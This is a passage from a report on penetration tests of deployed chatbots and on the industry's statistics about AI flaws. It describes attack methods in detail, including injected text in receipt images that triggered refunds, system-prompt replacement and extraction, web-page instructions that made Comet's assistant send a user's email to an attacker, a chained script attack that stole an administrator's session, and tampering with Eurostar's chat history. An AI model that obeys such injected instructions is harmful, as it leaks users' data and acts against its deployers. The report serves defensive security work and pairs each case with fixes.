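Text can also reach a system through an image. One of Kroll's retail clients had an application that read photographs of receipts, looked for a matching purchase and issued refunds automatically, but sent doubtful cases to staff. The testers added text to the image of an invoice and got the application to approve a refund without staff review. Kroll notes that this application wasn't a chatbot, but a chatbot that accepts photographs could have the same flaw.

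Kroll does not describe the client's fix. One sound fix would be for the model to read the figures from the receipt and for ordinary code to decide whether to pay. The code would compare the customer, items and amount with the shop's records and send any mismatch to staff. Injected text might still make the model misread the receipt, but it couldn't create a purchase in the records.

Filters in front of the model are less reliable. An online pharmacy's chatbot used a collection of drug fact sheets to answer questions, and a filter blocked messages that looked like attacks. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. The firm points to possible risks to users, but only the attacker sees a false answer extracted in a private chat. To endanger a patient, the attacker would have to influence someone else's conversation, for example through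 a planted document, and Kroll doesn't report doing that.

Filters can still be worth having. Kulkarni's colleagues got past a list of forbidden phrases within an hour. The company kept the list but added a second model to classify users' messages and a check on the replies. These two additions delayed each request by a total of 80 to 120 milliseconds. Even so, Roitburd and Kimmes warn that no known measure stops every injection.

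### Exposure of the system prompt

An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt, rather than just read it, takes control of the chatbot. Predatech's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Integrated Applications* describes a customer-support bot that allowed this. The user's browser sent the system prompt to the server with every message, and the server passed whatever it received to the model. The testers replaced the support instructions with a request for poems about cybersecurity, and the model wrote one.

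They also got the bot to produce harmful content. A stranger could have used it as a writing or coding assistant at the company's expense. Predatech reports similar problems in several other recent tests but doesn't say how many systems it tested.

The remedy is to store the prompt on the server and never accept a replacement from the browser. A conversation history that the server doesn't verify creates a similar opening. Predatech also suggests checking messages for attempted injection, but that would be a poor substitute here, because the attacker replaces the deployer's instructions before they reach the model rather than tricking the model into ignoring them.

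Even a prompt stored on the server can leak through the model's answers. Kulkarni's team tried seven kinds of direct injection. About four extracted the system prompt, and two made the assistant act outside its limits. The company now scans replies for signs of the prompt. A deployer can also limit the harm from a leak mostly to embarrassment by keeping passwords and private data out of the prompt and enforcing access rules elsewhere.

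### Permission decisions left to the model

Kulkarni's document assistant could create reports, tag documents and send notification emails. When a user asked for a report, the model chose the function and filled in the document's ID number. The team found that a user could get a report on someone else's document by phrasing the request carefully.

When a user called the report function directly, the company's server checked that the user had access to the document. Calls made through the model skipped this check because the developers had assumed that the model's requests were safe, even though the user was influencing them.

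Both routes now go through the same permission check, and the company treats the model's requests as untrusted input. The server should also take the user's identity from the login session, because if the model supplies it along with the document number, an attacker can try to change both.

Kroll examined a telephone support line with a related design. An AI agent verified callers by asking about their past transactions, then let them reset their passwords. The agent needed access to the transactions to check the answers, so Kroll warns that a successful injection could reveal the correct answers, and that the agent could also reset the password. Kroll describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report taking over an account.

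Kroll considered the design consistent with the client's tolerance for risk because human agents had used the same process for years. That comparison is a little generous, since an attacker can call an automated line repeatedly, and the automated agent may not notice a pattern that would make a person suspicious. A safer design would have separate code compare the answers, tell the model only whether the caller had passed, and keep the reset function locked until the caller was approved.

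### Missing access control on chats, files and assistants

Some platforms let employees build their own assistants, each with its own instructions and documents. Roitburd and Kimmes report that the assistants on one such platform had ascending ID numbers, so an ordinary user could guess the number of a colleague's assistant and send the server a request to add a new user to it. The server accepted the request, and the assistant appeared in the attacker's list.

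Attackers could then see documents the owner had stored with the assistant. The flaw also let them edit assistants, so they might have altered one that colleagues relied on. They wouldn't have needed prompt injection, because the platform would have saved the change.

The server had checked that the user was logged in, but not that the user was allowed to edit the assistant. Roitburd and Kimmes recommend checking permissions for every action through an access matrix (a table of who may do what) or through one central mechanism, which makes developers less likely to forget the check when they add a function. Long random IDs would be harder to guess but can't replace the check, since IDs also appear in links, logs and screenshots.

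### Model output displayed as active web content

Chatbots often write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The web page then converts the Markdown into HTML, and if the conversion lets a script through, the result is cross-site scripting.

Kroll found this kind of flaw in a health-insurance app whose chatbot produced a personalised brochure. The testers could generate a brochure containing malicious code, which an attacker might have used to steal health data. Kroll adds that the attacker would first have to get the script right, so the firm seems to have shown that the flaw existed without stealing any data.

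A chatbot's answer can leak data even without a script. In the system that Quarkslab tested, the chatbot could include images from any website, and browsers load images automatically. An injected instruction could make the chatbot put a summary of a patient's records into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The browser would then send the summary to the attacker when it requested the image.

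Deployers therefore have to deal with both scripts and outside content. They can have the page allow a short list of harmless formatting and display everything else as plain text. They can also set a content security policy, which tells the browser where scripts and images may come from. Instructing the model never to produce scripts or outside images is much weaker, because an attacker can try to override the instruction.

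### How modest flaws gave administrator access

Quarkslab then got a script into the chatbot's answers. At first, the script ran only in the tester's own conversation and could steal only the tester's own session. Two ordinary web flaws made the attack far more serious.

| Flaw | Effect on its own | Contribution to the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page runs scripts in the chatbot's answers | A user can run a script in their own browser | Provides code that can attack another user |
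| The server doesn't check who owns a conversation | Users can read other people's chats | Brings the script into a victim's browser |
| Scripts can read the session cookie | No harm until a script gets onto the page | Lets the attacker log in as the victim |

The attacker gets the chatbot to produce an answer containing a script, and the application saves the answer with the conversation. Each conversation has a predictable web address that any logged-in user can open. The attacker persuades an administrator to follow a link to the conversation. The administrator's browser runs the script, which sends the administrator's session cookie to the attacker, who then has full control of the platform.

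Fixing any one of these flaws would interrupt the attack as described, but the fixes don't offer equal protection:

- Setting the cookie so that scripts can't read it would stop the attacker from copying the session. The script would still run in the administrator's browser, and might be able to act with the administrator's permissions while the page was open.
- An ownership check would keep ordinary users out of the attacker's conversation. But if administrators review flagged conversations, they have a legitimate reason to open it, and the check would let them in.
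- Cleaning the chatbot's answers removes the script, so the administrator would see only harmless text.

Quarkslab considers cleaning the model's output the most important fix. It works with any model and against any wording of the attack. The page should clean stored user messages in the same way, or an attacker could try typing the script directly. The client still has to add the ownership check, since without it users could read each other's medical conversations.

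The attack worked only if a victim followed a link. Still, if the testers had rated the three flaws separately, they might have called each one moderate and given the client little sense of urgency. Testers who find a combination like this can record it as a separate finding, with a severity based on the final result.

### Tools with more power than the task needs

In *AI Security*, a description of its services, the testing firm SRLabs says prompt injection needs three things to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. These conditions are useful for judging a chatbot's tools, although a refund triggered by prompt injection can do harm without any data leaving the company.

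Perplexity's web browser Comet had all three. Its built-in assistant can read pages, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test it before launch, and later provided a quotation for the firm's public account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers first divided the system into the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then traced how each tool could move data between the two.

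This led them to a serious attack, which they demonstrated in April 2025. A user asks the assistant to summarise a web page that an attacker controls. Instructions on the page make the assistant open Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and the assistant sends the user's emails to the attacker's server. The testers found four ways to present the instructions, and these often worked better when combined. In one case, a trivial change to the wording made the attack fail.

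Trail of Bits recommends giving an assistant only the permissions it needs, and treating web content as less trustworthy than the user's request or the system prompt. Limiting permissions is much easier for a shop's chatbot, which doesn't need to open a customer's email. Comet is meant to act across websites, so removing that ability would remove much of the product. A browser assistant could instead ask the user before moving from a public page to a logged-in account, though frequent requests might teach people to click "yes" without reading. Perplexity's head of security says the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch.

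Excess power often comes from the account the assistant uses. In an example SRLabs based on the general pattern of its findings, a support assistant needs to read the user's own ticket and search the public help articles, but its account can also read every ticket in the organisation, search the internal wiki, manage user accounts and obtain an identity token that works outside the application. An attacker whose injection succeeds can use all of this access.

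The deployer can fix this by listing what the assistant needs, comparing the list with what its account allows, and removing the rest. SRLabs checks accounts and configuration before it tests the model, because it has found that ordinary mistakes are the easiest way in. In the one case it describes, an outside review that nobody had commissioned, a debugging feature left on in a live assistant led the reviewers to administrator credentials and then to the assistant's identity tokens, without any attack on the model. SRLabs warns that this was "One case, not a population."

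### Retrieval that crosses user or customer boundaries

In another of usd's tests, users could upload a document and ask the chatbot about it. The browser sent the document's ID number to the server, which inserted it directly into a database query. The testers changed that value to make the query return every document on the system. Roitburd and Kimmes conclude that an attacker could have read everything users had uploaded.

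The flaw was in the database query, not the model. The model answered a question from the documents it was given, as designed, so better training or a stricter system prompt would have made no difference. A parameterised query would have prevented the attack. The query also needs to select only documents that the logged-in user may read. Otherwise, someone who learned another document's ID number could request that document.

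Kulkarni describes a less clear-cut case, in which a system asked about a loan's interest rate sometimes also retrieved the next passage of the document, which contained the borrower's Social Security number. In about 15% of the team's test cases, the system answered broad follow-up questions with personal data that the user hadn't specifically asked for.

Whether this is a leak depends on what the user is allowed to see. An employee who is allowed to open the whole loan application gains nothing by getting the number from the chatbot. But if the employee is allowed to see only the loan terms, or if the chatbot's answer goes to a customer, the number has reached someone who shouldn't have it. The auditors need to know these access rules before they can write the finding.

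The company improved how it split documents around personal data. It also scanned answers for government ID and account numbers, and regenerated any that contained one. Such a scan can miss unusual formats, as Abacus Group's testers found when a transcript filter missed numbers written as words. For data that a user must never see, the system should apply the user's permissions when it searches, so that the data never reaches the model.

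### Wrong or off-purpose answers

A chatbot can fail its users even when nobody attacks it. Kroll found that the chatbot in the health-insurance app went beyond the guidance it was supposed to give, and the company's guardrails had not stopped it.

SRLabs declines work that is mainly about content safety or bias, and argues that odd output is a vulnerability only if it leads to an action or disclosure. That is a reasonable limit for a security test, but a pharmacy would still want to know if its chatbot invented a dose, so it may need to commission a separate test of the chatbot's answers.

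Singapore's pilot programme for AI testing included tests of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes two sets of tests, both run on copies of the system. The French firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts covering six kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and misinformation. An automated judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and counted scores of 3 or more as successful attacks.

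Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, simulated ordinary customers instead. It ran about 100 conversations on each topic that AskMax covers and used three automated judges. One judge looked for invented answers by splitting each reply into claims and checking whether the airport's information supported each one. The others looked for offensive language and for refusals to answer questions that AskMax should have been able to answer. The testers adjusted the judges over three or four rounds, and people checked a sample of the results.

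This method can find claims that the airport's information doesn't support, but not mistakes in the information itself, such as an out-of-date transit rule. Counting needless refusals also matters, because a chatbot that refused everything could otherwise get a perfect safety score.

The airport let the foundation publish its name and the method, but the case study gives no failure rates. It reports that the testers changed their priorities after noticing recurring patterns, though it doesn't describe the patterns. In a second case from the same pilot, AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX took 68 prompts from the maker of a customer-service chatbot and applied ten attack methods to each, producing 680 tests of cultural, racial, religious and general safety. The results chart is labelled "disguised", so readers can't tell how well the chatbot did. The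 maker had also listed accuracy as a priority, but the pilot didn't test it.

A deployer can reduce wrong answers by requiring the chatbot to rely on approved documents and to decline when they don't contain the answer. Citations help but are not enough, since the pharmacy chatbot in Kroll's account cited its fact sheets and the testers still got it to give false information. A deployer can handle off-purpose conversations by narrowing the permitted topics and passing difficult cases to staff. Another of Kroll's retail clients plans to bring in staff when a customer becomes angry.

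### Uncontrolled cost

Predatech warns that without a limit on requests, an attacker could automate them to run up a company's bill or use up its allowance. Unlimited use also makes other attacks easier. In Quarkslab's test, it let the testers send enough prompts to discover how the chatbot handled formatted text.

Predatech recommends separate limits for each user, each session and the application as a whole. An overall spending cap protects the budget, but if it is the only limit, a single attacker can use it up and shut out everyone else. The limits should also cover the amount of text the model processes, because a few very long requests can cost as much as many short ones. If the chatbot can call tools repeatedly before it answers, it also needs a maximum number of steps. SRLabs tests for loops that never end.

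A limit also has to identify users reliably. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ExpressAI, ExpressVPN's chat service. One limit counted requests by a network address that the sender could supply, so a sender could avoid it by repeatedly changing the address. The server needs to get the address from its own network equipment or, once people have logged in, count requests by account. The testers rated the flaw as low, and ExpressVPN fixed it during the test.

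### ExpressAI, an audit published in full

The faulty limit was one of 19 findings in the ExpressAI report by the Berlin firm Cure53. Five testers spent a total of 22 days on the audit in March 2026, with access to the source code and a staging copy of the service. The audit covered the browser code, the backend servers, the encryption, the cloud setup and the enclave, a protected environment meant to keep conversations private from whoever runs the machines.

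Heiderich and colleagues classed six of the findings as vulnerabilities and the other 13 as weaknesses that would be harder to exploit. Three vulnerabilities were rated high, and all three came from ordinary software errors:

- The browser was supposed to verify a signed statement from the server's hardware showing that the enclave was running the right software. The code recorded the check as passed without doing it. Someone who controlled the backend could have substituted altered software, and users' browsers would have accepted it.
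- The server blocked access to internal management functions by comparing each requested address with a list, but it did so before fully decoding the address. A logged-in user could get past the list, change the settings of an enclave and cut other users off from a model.
- A specially prepared Word document could make a model unavailable to everyone who used the same enclave. The cause was a previously unknown flaw in another developer's software for reading such files. No corrected version existed, so the testers recommended a protective change in ExpressAI's own code.

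The ratings again depend heavily on the tester's judgment. The Word document flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5 and is rated high. The same testers gave a medium rating to a weakness in how ExpressAI derived encryption keys from passwords, although it scored 6.8.

ExpressVPN fixed 13 of the 19 findings, and Cure53 confirmed the fixes. Two more were false alarms. The company declined to act on the remaining four and gave its reasons in the report. For example, Cure53 wanted limits on outgoing traffic from the machines that host the enclaves, to make it harder for an intruder to remove data. ExpressVPN replied that the limits would matter only if someone had already broken into those machines, which it considered extremely unlikely. Cure53 had recommended them for that situation. Because the report is public, readers can weigh both positions.

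The ExpressAI report's stated focus areas don't include prompt injection, although the testers did examine whether database queries written by the model were safe. The lack of a finding on prompt injection is therefore not evidence that ExpressAI resists it. The public account of the Comet audit covers prompt injection in detail but gives no success rates, severity ratings or full list of findings.

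Cure53 concluded that ExpressAI met its stated privacy aims, and a company has good reason to publish a favorable result. Clients can usually keep less favorable reports private, so published audits probably make chatbots look safer than a random sample of private audits would.

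## How often tests find serious flaws: pooled figures from testing firms

Pooled figures from testing firms depend less on the selection of striking cases, because they can include clients that would never release their own reports. In 2026, Cobalt, which sells penetration tests through an online platform, and CyberCX, a security company in Australia and New Zealand, each published separate figures for AI systems. Neither set distinguishes chatbots from other AI applications.

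### High-risk findings in Cobalt's tests

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cyentia, a research firm, analysed records that Cobalt supplied after removing its clients' names. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, a label that includes critical flaws, compared with 12% of findings across all tests.

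The firms' public summaries leave out how many of the 16,500 tests involved AI, but Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) breaks the AI findings down by type, and its percentages give some indication of the sample size.

| Flaw | Share of AI findings | Share of these rated high risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% |
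| Excessive agency (overpowered tools) | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

If half of the findings in the last row were high risk, that row must contain at least two findings. Two findings are 0.5% of about 400. The smallest total that reproduces every percentage in the table is 402, of which 151 would be prompt injections. I inferred this total from rounded figures, and a larger one could also fit. If 402 is right, the 50% in the last row means one finding out of two, which is very little support for Cobalt's description of these flaws as catastrophic.

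At five to ten findings per test, 402 findings would come from only 40 to 80 tests. The gap between 32% and 12% is still too wide to be sampling error. If the findings were independent, the margin of error on the 32% would be about five percentage points, but the true margin is larger because several findings can come from the same badly built application.

The breakdown by type is less stable. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists SQL injection as the most common finding in AI tests during 2024, at 19.4%, followed by insecure output handling (14.5%), prompt injection (11.5%) and stored cross-site scripting, which runs a script saved on the site (9.7%). These percentages could come from as few as 165 findings, including 32 SQL injections, and a few carelessly written applications could account for most of those 32.

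Prompt injection's share then more than tripled. Testers may have become better at it, or started recording it by name rather than recording only its consequence. The newer breakdown doesn't list SQL injection, but its five rows cover only 58.5% of findings, so SQL injection could still be common among the rest.

### Why clients fixed so few of the flaws

Clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, up from 21% in the previous year's edition. The 38% resolution rate was the lowest of any type of test. Cobalt gives a rate of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

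In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann blames the low fix rate largely on problems inside the models, which a client's security staff often can't fix themselves. The breakdown by type allows a rough check. Multiplying the two percentages for prompt injection puts high-risk prompt injections at about 13% of all AI findings, or about 40% of the high-risk ones. If clients fixed none of these, they would have had to fix 64% of the other high-risk findings to reach 38% overall. That is close to the 69% that Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reports for serious findings from all types of test a year earlier. Ollmann's explanation could therefore account for most of the gap in 2026.

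This explanation works less well for the year before, when prompt injection made up a much smaller share of findings. Even if every prompt injection had been serious and impossible to fix, clients would still have left about two-thirds of the other serious findings open. Deployers can also limit the damage from prompt injection without changing the model, for example by removing unneeded tools. Cobalt's summaries don't include resolution rates for each type of flaw, which would show how much of the backlog depends on model providers.

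Time may explain another part of the gap. Most AI applications are new, so clients have had less time to fix flaws in them than flaws found in ordinary software four or five years ago. If the 2026 figure also includes AI findings from earlier years, some of the rise from 21% to 38% may come from clients fixing flaws found earlier.

An open finding also doesn't prove that anyone is still exposed. Cobalt describes the unresolved flaws as "rotting in production", but a client may have withdrawn the application or otherwise made the flaw harmless without updating the record.

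### How fixes can take longer while more get done

The median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026, even though clients fixed a larger share. Both can be true because the median covers only fixed findings, so flaws that stay open don't affect it.

Suppose testers report ten high-risk flaws each year. In the first year, the client fixes two easy ones, in 10 and 28 days. In the second year, it fixes two equally easy ones just as quickly and also fixes two harder ones.

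| | Flaws fixed, out of ten | Days taken | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 2 | 10, 28 | 19 |
| Second year | 4 | 10, 28, 44, 90 | 36 |

The client has improved, but its median has nearly doubled. Cobalt believes something similar happened among its clients. It thinks they made only the easy repairs in 2025 and then moved on to flaws that required redesigning the application, working with suppliers or retraining models.

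That is plausible, but the published figures don't prove it. The median would also have risen to 36 days if clients had made only easy repairs and taken longer over each one. Comparing repair times for the same type of flaw in both years would help distinguish the two explanations. The starting point is also somewhat uncertain, because Cobalt calls the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report. In the example above, the mean rises from 19 to 43 days, so comparing a mean from one year with a median from the next could give a misleading trend.

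A better measure is the half-life, which Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) defines as the number of days it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life was 10 days at the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. Clients have fixed only 38% of the AI findings, so on a simple count these findings as a group have no half-life yet. A more careful estimate would allow for flaws reported too recently for anyone to have fixed them.

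CyberCX's public material has no comparable figures. In *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), Liam O'Shannessy, who runs part of the firm's testing practice, said organisations were getting better at acting on critical findings, but he gave no numbers.

### CyberCX's figures and its seven classes of flaw

CyberCX (2026) reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe flaw, meaning one rated high or critical. That is almost double the rate for web applications. The firm's data covers over 70,000 findings from more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers in three years.

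An independent synthesis of the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026) gives the exact rate for web applications as 26%. That appears to be an average over the three years, because the rate for 2025 alone was 24.3%. O'Shannessy says the AI figure covers tests from "last year", so the gap within 2025 may be slightly wider than in the headline comparison.

CyberCX found severe flaws much less often in AI applications than in the worst systems it tested. It found a severe flaw in 71% of tests of internal networks and 78% of reviews of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. Mobile apps were at the low end, at 16%.

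CyberCX's published figures don't include the number of AI tests either. If the firm ran 20 tests and found severe flaws in ten, the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. With severe flaws in 50 of 100 tests, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%, clearly above the rate for web applications.

The synthesis lists seven classes of flaw that recurred in the AI tests, and Shadow AI Watch (2026) lists the same seven in a separate account of the report.

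| Class | What CyberCX's testers found |
| --- | --- |
| Identity and permissions handled inside the model | Prompts could overwrite the details of who the user was and what they could access |
| Weak or missing guardrails | Testers could obtain sensitive information or trigger privileged actions |
| Prompt injection | Testers could gain privileges, extract data or corrupt it |
| Lack of content filtering | General-purpose models produced profanity, hate speech and racism |
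| Exposed system prompt | Testers could extract the deployer's hidden instructions |
| Model bias | Answers reflected bias about gender, race, age or disability, or reinforced the user's assumptions |
| Insecure use of new standards | Connections using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data, had authentication flaws |

The accounts of the report give no count for each class. The classes also overlap, since prompt injection is a common way to extract a system prompt or get past a guardrail. So one weakness could produce several findings. That wouldn't change CyberCX's 50%, which counts each test once, but it would affect a percentage of findings, such as Cobalt's.

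Two of the classes, bias and offensive content, may not count as security flaws. SRLabs, for instance, excludes work mainly about them. If CyberCX rated any such output as severe, some AI tests may be counted in the 50% because of a problem that a web application test would never cover.

The seven classes also leave out most of the ordinary web flaws that usd and Quarkslab found around chatbots. CyberCX reports many of these flaws in its web application results, where broken access control made up 26.0% of severe findings in 2025 and injection flaws made up another 18.9%. More than half of those injection flaws were cross-site scripting. When one engagement includes several kinds of test, CyberCX now splits the results by service. If testers assessed a chatbot and its website together, a script hidden in the chatbot's answers could count against either one, depending on how they filed it.

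### Why 32% and 50% can't be compared

Cobalt's 32% is a share of findings, while CyberCX's 50% is a share of tests. A client can use Cobalt's figure to estimate how much of a typical list of findings is urgent, and CyberCX's to estimate how likely a test is to find anything urgent.

The difference is large even for identical systems. Suppose that each finding has the same chance, s, of being high risk, and that findings are independent. A test with k findings then contains at least one high-risk finding with probability:

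1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Findings per test | If 12% of findings are high risk | If 32% of findings are high risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% of tests | 32% of tests |
| 5 | 47% of tests | 85% of tests |
| 10 | 72% of tests | 98% of tests |

With five findings per test, Cobalt's overall share of 12% would mean that 47% of tests had a high-risk finding, almost the same as CyberCX's rate for AI. Cobalt's 32% share would raise that to 85% of tests. A firm that found severe flaws in half its tests, with five findings in each, would have rated only about 13% of its findings as severe, and could truthfully publish either number.

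Real findings aren't independent, because a badly built system tends to have several serious flaws. Suppose ten tests produce five findings each, and six of the 50 findings, or 12%, are high risk. If those six are spread as widely as possible, six tests contain one. If five come from one test and the sixth from another, only two tests do. The share of tests with a high-risk finding can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%, even though the share of high-risk findings is 12% in each case.

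CyberCX's data may show strong clustering of this kind. The synthesis of the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* gives an average of three to four critical or high findings per engagement, but only about a third of engagements had any. If the average covers all engagements, those with such findings must have averaged around ten each.

Comparing the two firms properly would require the number of AI tests, the number of findings in each and how many of those were severe. Without these, even the ratios are hard to compare, because Cobalt's AI figure is 2.7 times its average for all tests, while CyberCX's is about twice its rate for web applications alone.

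### What security staff said in the survey

Cobalt's report also includes a survey by Emerald Research of 450 security professionals, half of them leaders and half practitioners. The survey results are separate from the penetration test results and depend on what respondents knew and were willing to report.

Of the respondents, 19% said their organisation had had a security incident involving AI or language models in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. If everyone in those two groups had had an incident, the figure would be 56%.

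Many of the incidents did not involve a flaw in the organisation's own chatbot. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) lists shadow AI as the most common type, at 44%. This means staff using AI tools without approval, for example by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. Improper output handling and data or model poisoning followed at 41% each, and prompt injection accounted for 34%. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer. If the 34% refers to the organisations that reported an incident, it represents about 29 of the 450 respondents, or 6%.

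In the same survey, 57% of executives said that their organisation consistently met repair deadlines for security flaws in general, compared with 15% of practitioners. Meeting the deadlines was described as a struggle by 77% of practitioners and 37% of executives.

Cobalt calls the difference "a massive governance failure". But it doesn't mention pairing executives with practitioners from the same companies in its description of the survey, so some of the gap could come from differences between employers. The penetration test data fits the practitioners' view better. Cobalt reports that organisations often set a seven-day deadline, while the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings.

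### How far the figures can be trusted

The most obvious bias comes from who buys tests. Shadow AI Watch argues that organisations that never test their systems probably have more severe flaws than CyberCX's clients do. That may be true of careless organisations, but clients are likely to have their riskiest applications tested, such as a chatbot that can issue refunds rather than one that only gives opening hours. The two effects bias the figures in opposite directions, and neither firm's data shows which is stronger.

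A more serious problem with the comparison to ordinary software is that many AI applications are being tested for the first time. A shop may have tested its website annually for several years, fixing some serious flaws each time, before it added a chatbot. The chatbot would then look worse partly because it is new. Comparing first tests of chatbots with first tests of websites would correct for this, but neither firm has published such figures.

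Cobalt argues that novelty doesn't explain its results, because the gap between AI and other software has stayed the same for two years. But its 2025 report covered AI tests from 2022 to 2025, and the 2026 study covers five years, so the two editions probably share many findings. New clients also keep bringing in untested chatbots, so the gap could persist even if individual chatbots became safer after each test. CyberCX's results don't show whether novelty is the cause, because they also mix new and established systems.

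The scope of a test can change Cobalt's percentages even when the danger stays the same. Suppose a website test finds two high-risk flaws and 15 minor ones, such as missing security headers. The high-risk share is 12%. A test limited to the site's chatbot finds two equally serious flaws and four minor ones, so the share is 33%. Minor findings can make up much of the total. In CyberCX's external network tests, problems with domain settings and weak encryption accounted for over 40% of findings but less than 1% of the severe ones. A firm's reporting habits can also change the share. Tagwercher Web Application Security leaves everything below high severity out of its written report, so its high-risk share would always be 100%.

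CyberCX's measure avoids this problem, since adding minor findings to a test doesn't change whether it contains a severe one. But it still depends on the firm's severity scale, because rating a single finding high instead of medium can change whether the test counts as having a severe flaw. Severity is especially uncertain for prompt injection, whose effects range from an off-topic poem to stolen email. Cobalt's testers rated only about a third of their prompt injection findings as high risk.

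Both firms also sell services that address the flaws they report. Ollmann recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt offers, to clients who can't wait for model providers. In support, Cobalt reports that organisations that test continuously resolved 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% at those that test mainly for compliance. Organisations with larger security teams may be more likely both to test continuously and to fix flaws quickly. Cyentia's involvement makes calculation errors less likely, but Cobalt's testers assigned the ratings it analysed, and Cobalt's clients chose the systems tested.

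Commercial interest is easiest to see in how the firm words its results. Cobalt said in the headline of *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) that clients had resolved "just 21% of GenAI app flaws", but the report behind it gave that rate only for serious flaws.

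## Flaws that outside researchers reported in named chatbots

When outside researchers name the company whose chatbot they tested, the company can reply and other specialists can dispute the findings. In December 2025, Pen Test Partners publicly reported four issues in Eurostar's chatbot. Eurostar replied, and other specialists disputed whether most of the issues were vulnerabilities.

### The four issues in Eurostar's chatbot

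Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and continental Europe, built the chatbot to answer general enquiries. Ross Donald, who heads a testing team at Pen Test Partners, came across it while planning a train trip, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

| Issue | Missing check | What Donald showed | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail bypass | The server verified only the newest message | Text that no filter had approved reached the model | Keep the history on the server, or verify all of it |
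| Exposed system prompt | Only the model's own training kept the prompt out of its answers | The model revealed its instructions and the name of the underlying model | Keep secrets out of the prompt |
| HTML injection | The page didn't clean the model's answers | His own browser displayed web code of his choosing | Clean every answer before displaying it |
| Unverified IDs | The server accepted any value as a conversation or message ID | Values such as "1" and "hello" worked | Create the IDs on the server and tie them to the user's session |

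The guardrail bypass was the most important flaw because it gave access to the prompt and the HTML. The browser resent the whole conversation with every turn, but the server never checked the signatures its filter had put on older messages. Willing explains that a user could alter those messages in the browser, and the server would pass them to the model as trusted context if the latest message looked harmless.

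Eurostar had therefore built a sound control but applied it to only one message in the conversation. Kaya and colleagues' study of plugins found other chatbots that also relied on the browser for the conversation history.

The simplest fix is for the server to keep the history. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation ID, and the server adds the message to its own copy, so the customer can't edit earlier messages. But if the server looked up a conversation by ID without checking whose it was, a customer could load a stranger's chat. To move the history to its server safely, Eurostar would also have had to fix the unverified IDs.

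The other fix leaves the history in the browser and verifies all of it. The server computes a signature from the text and a secret key that only the server holds, so changing a single letter makes the signature invalid. Checking each message's signature separately would stop a user from rewriting messages. It wouldn't necessarily stop the user from deleting some, reordering them or copying in an approved message from another conversation. One signature over the entire history prevents all of these, provided that it covers the conversation ID, the order of the messages, and the role and text of each one. On every turn, the server would:

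1. recompute the signature and reject the request if it doesn't match;
2. run the guardrail on the new message;
3. send the verified history and the new message to the model;
4. add the answer and sign the longer history.

Even then, a user could send back an older copy with a genuine signature and continue from that point. This does no harm in a conversation about luggage rules, but it could matter if the missing part recorded a refund. To prevent this, the server would need to remember which copy was the latest, and it would probably be easier to store the whole conversation.

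Either fix makes the history authentic but not harmless. The filter should still check the conversation as a whole, because messages that look harmless on their own may be harmful in combination.

After getting past the guardrail, Donald used prompt injection to obtain the system prompt and the model's name, though models sometimes get their own names wrong. The prompt instructed the model to write its answers in HTML, and the page displayed whatever the model returned. Donald tried only harmless examples. An attacker could have made the chatbot return a script or a phishing link, but only in the attacker's own chat window, which security researchers call self-XSS. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) notes that Donald could target only himself and could not reach other customers' data.

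The unverified IDs might have changed that, because if Eurostar's server saved conversations and replayed them by ID, an attacker might have been able to plant a script in another customer's chat. Donald saw "a clear path" to such an attack but did not test it, and he didn't know how Eurostar stored its chats.

### Six months from report to publication

Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar's disclosure address on 11 June 2025. It received no acknowledgement and no reply to a follow-up on 18 June, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The firm contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July and was told to use the company's disclosure programme, which it had already done.

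Weeks later, Eurostar said it had no record of the report. In the meantime it had outsourced its disclosure programme and opened a new page with a form, and the original email was not transferred. Donald asked how many other reports had been lost the same way.

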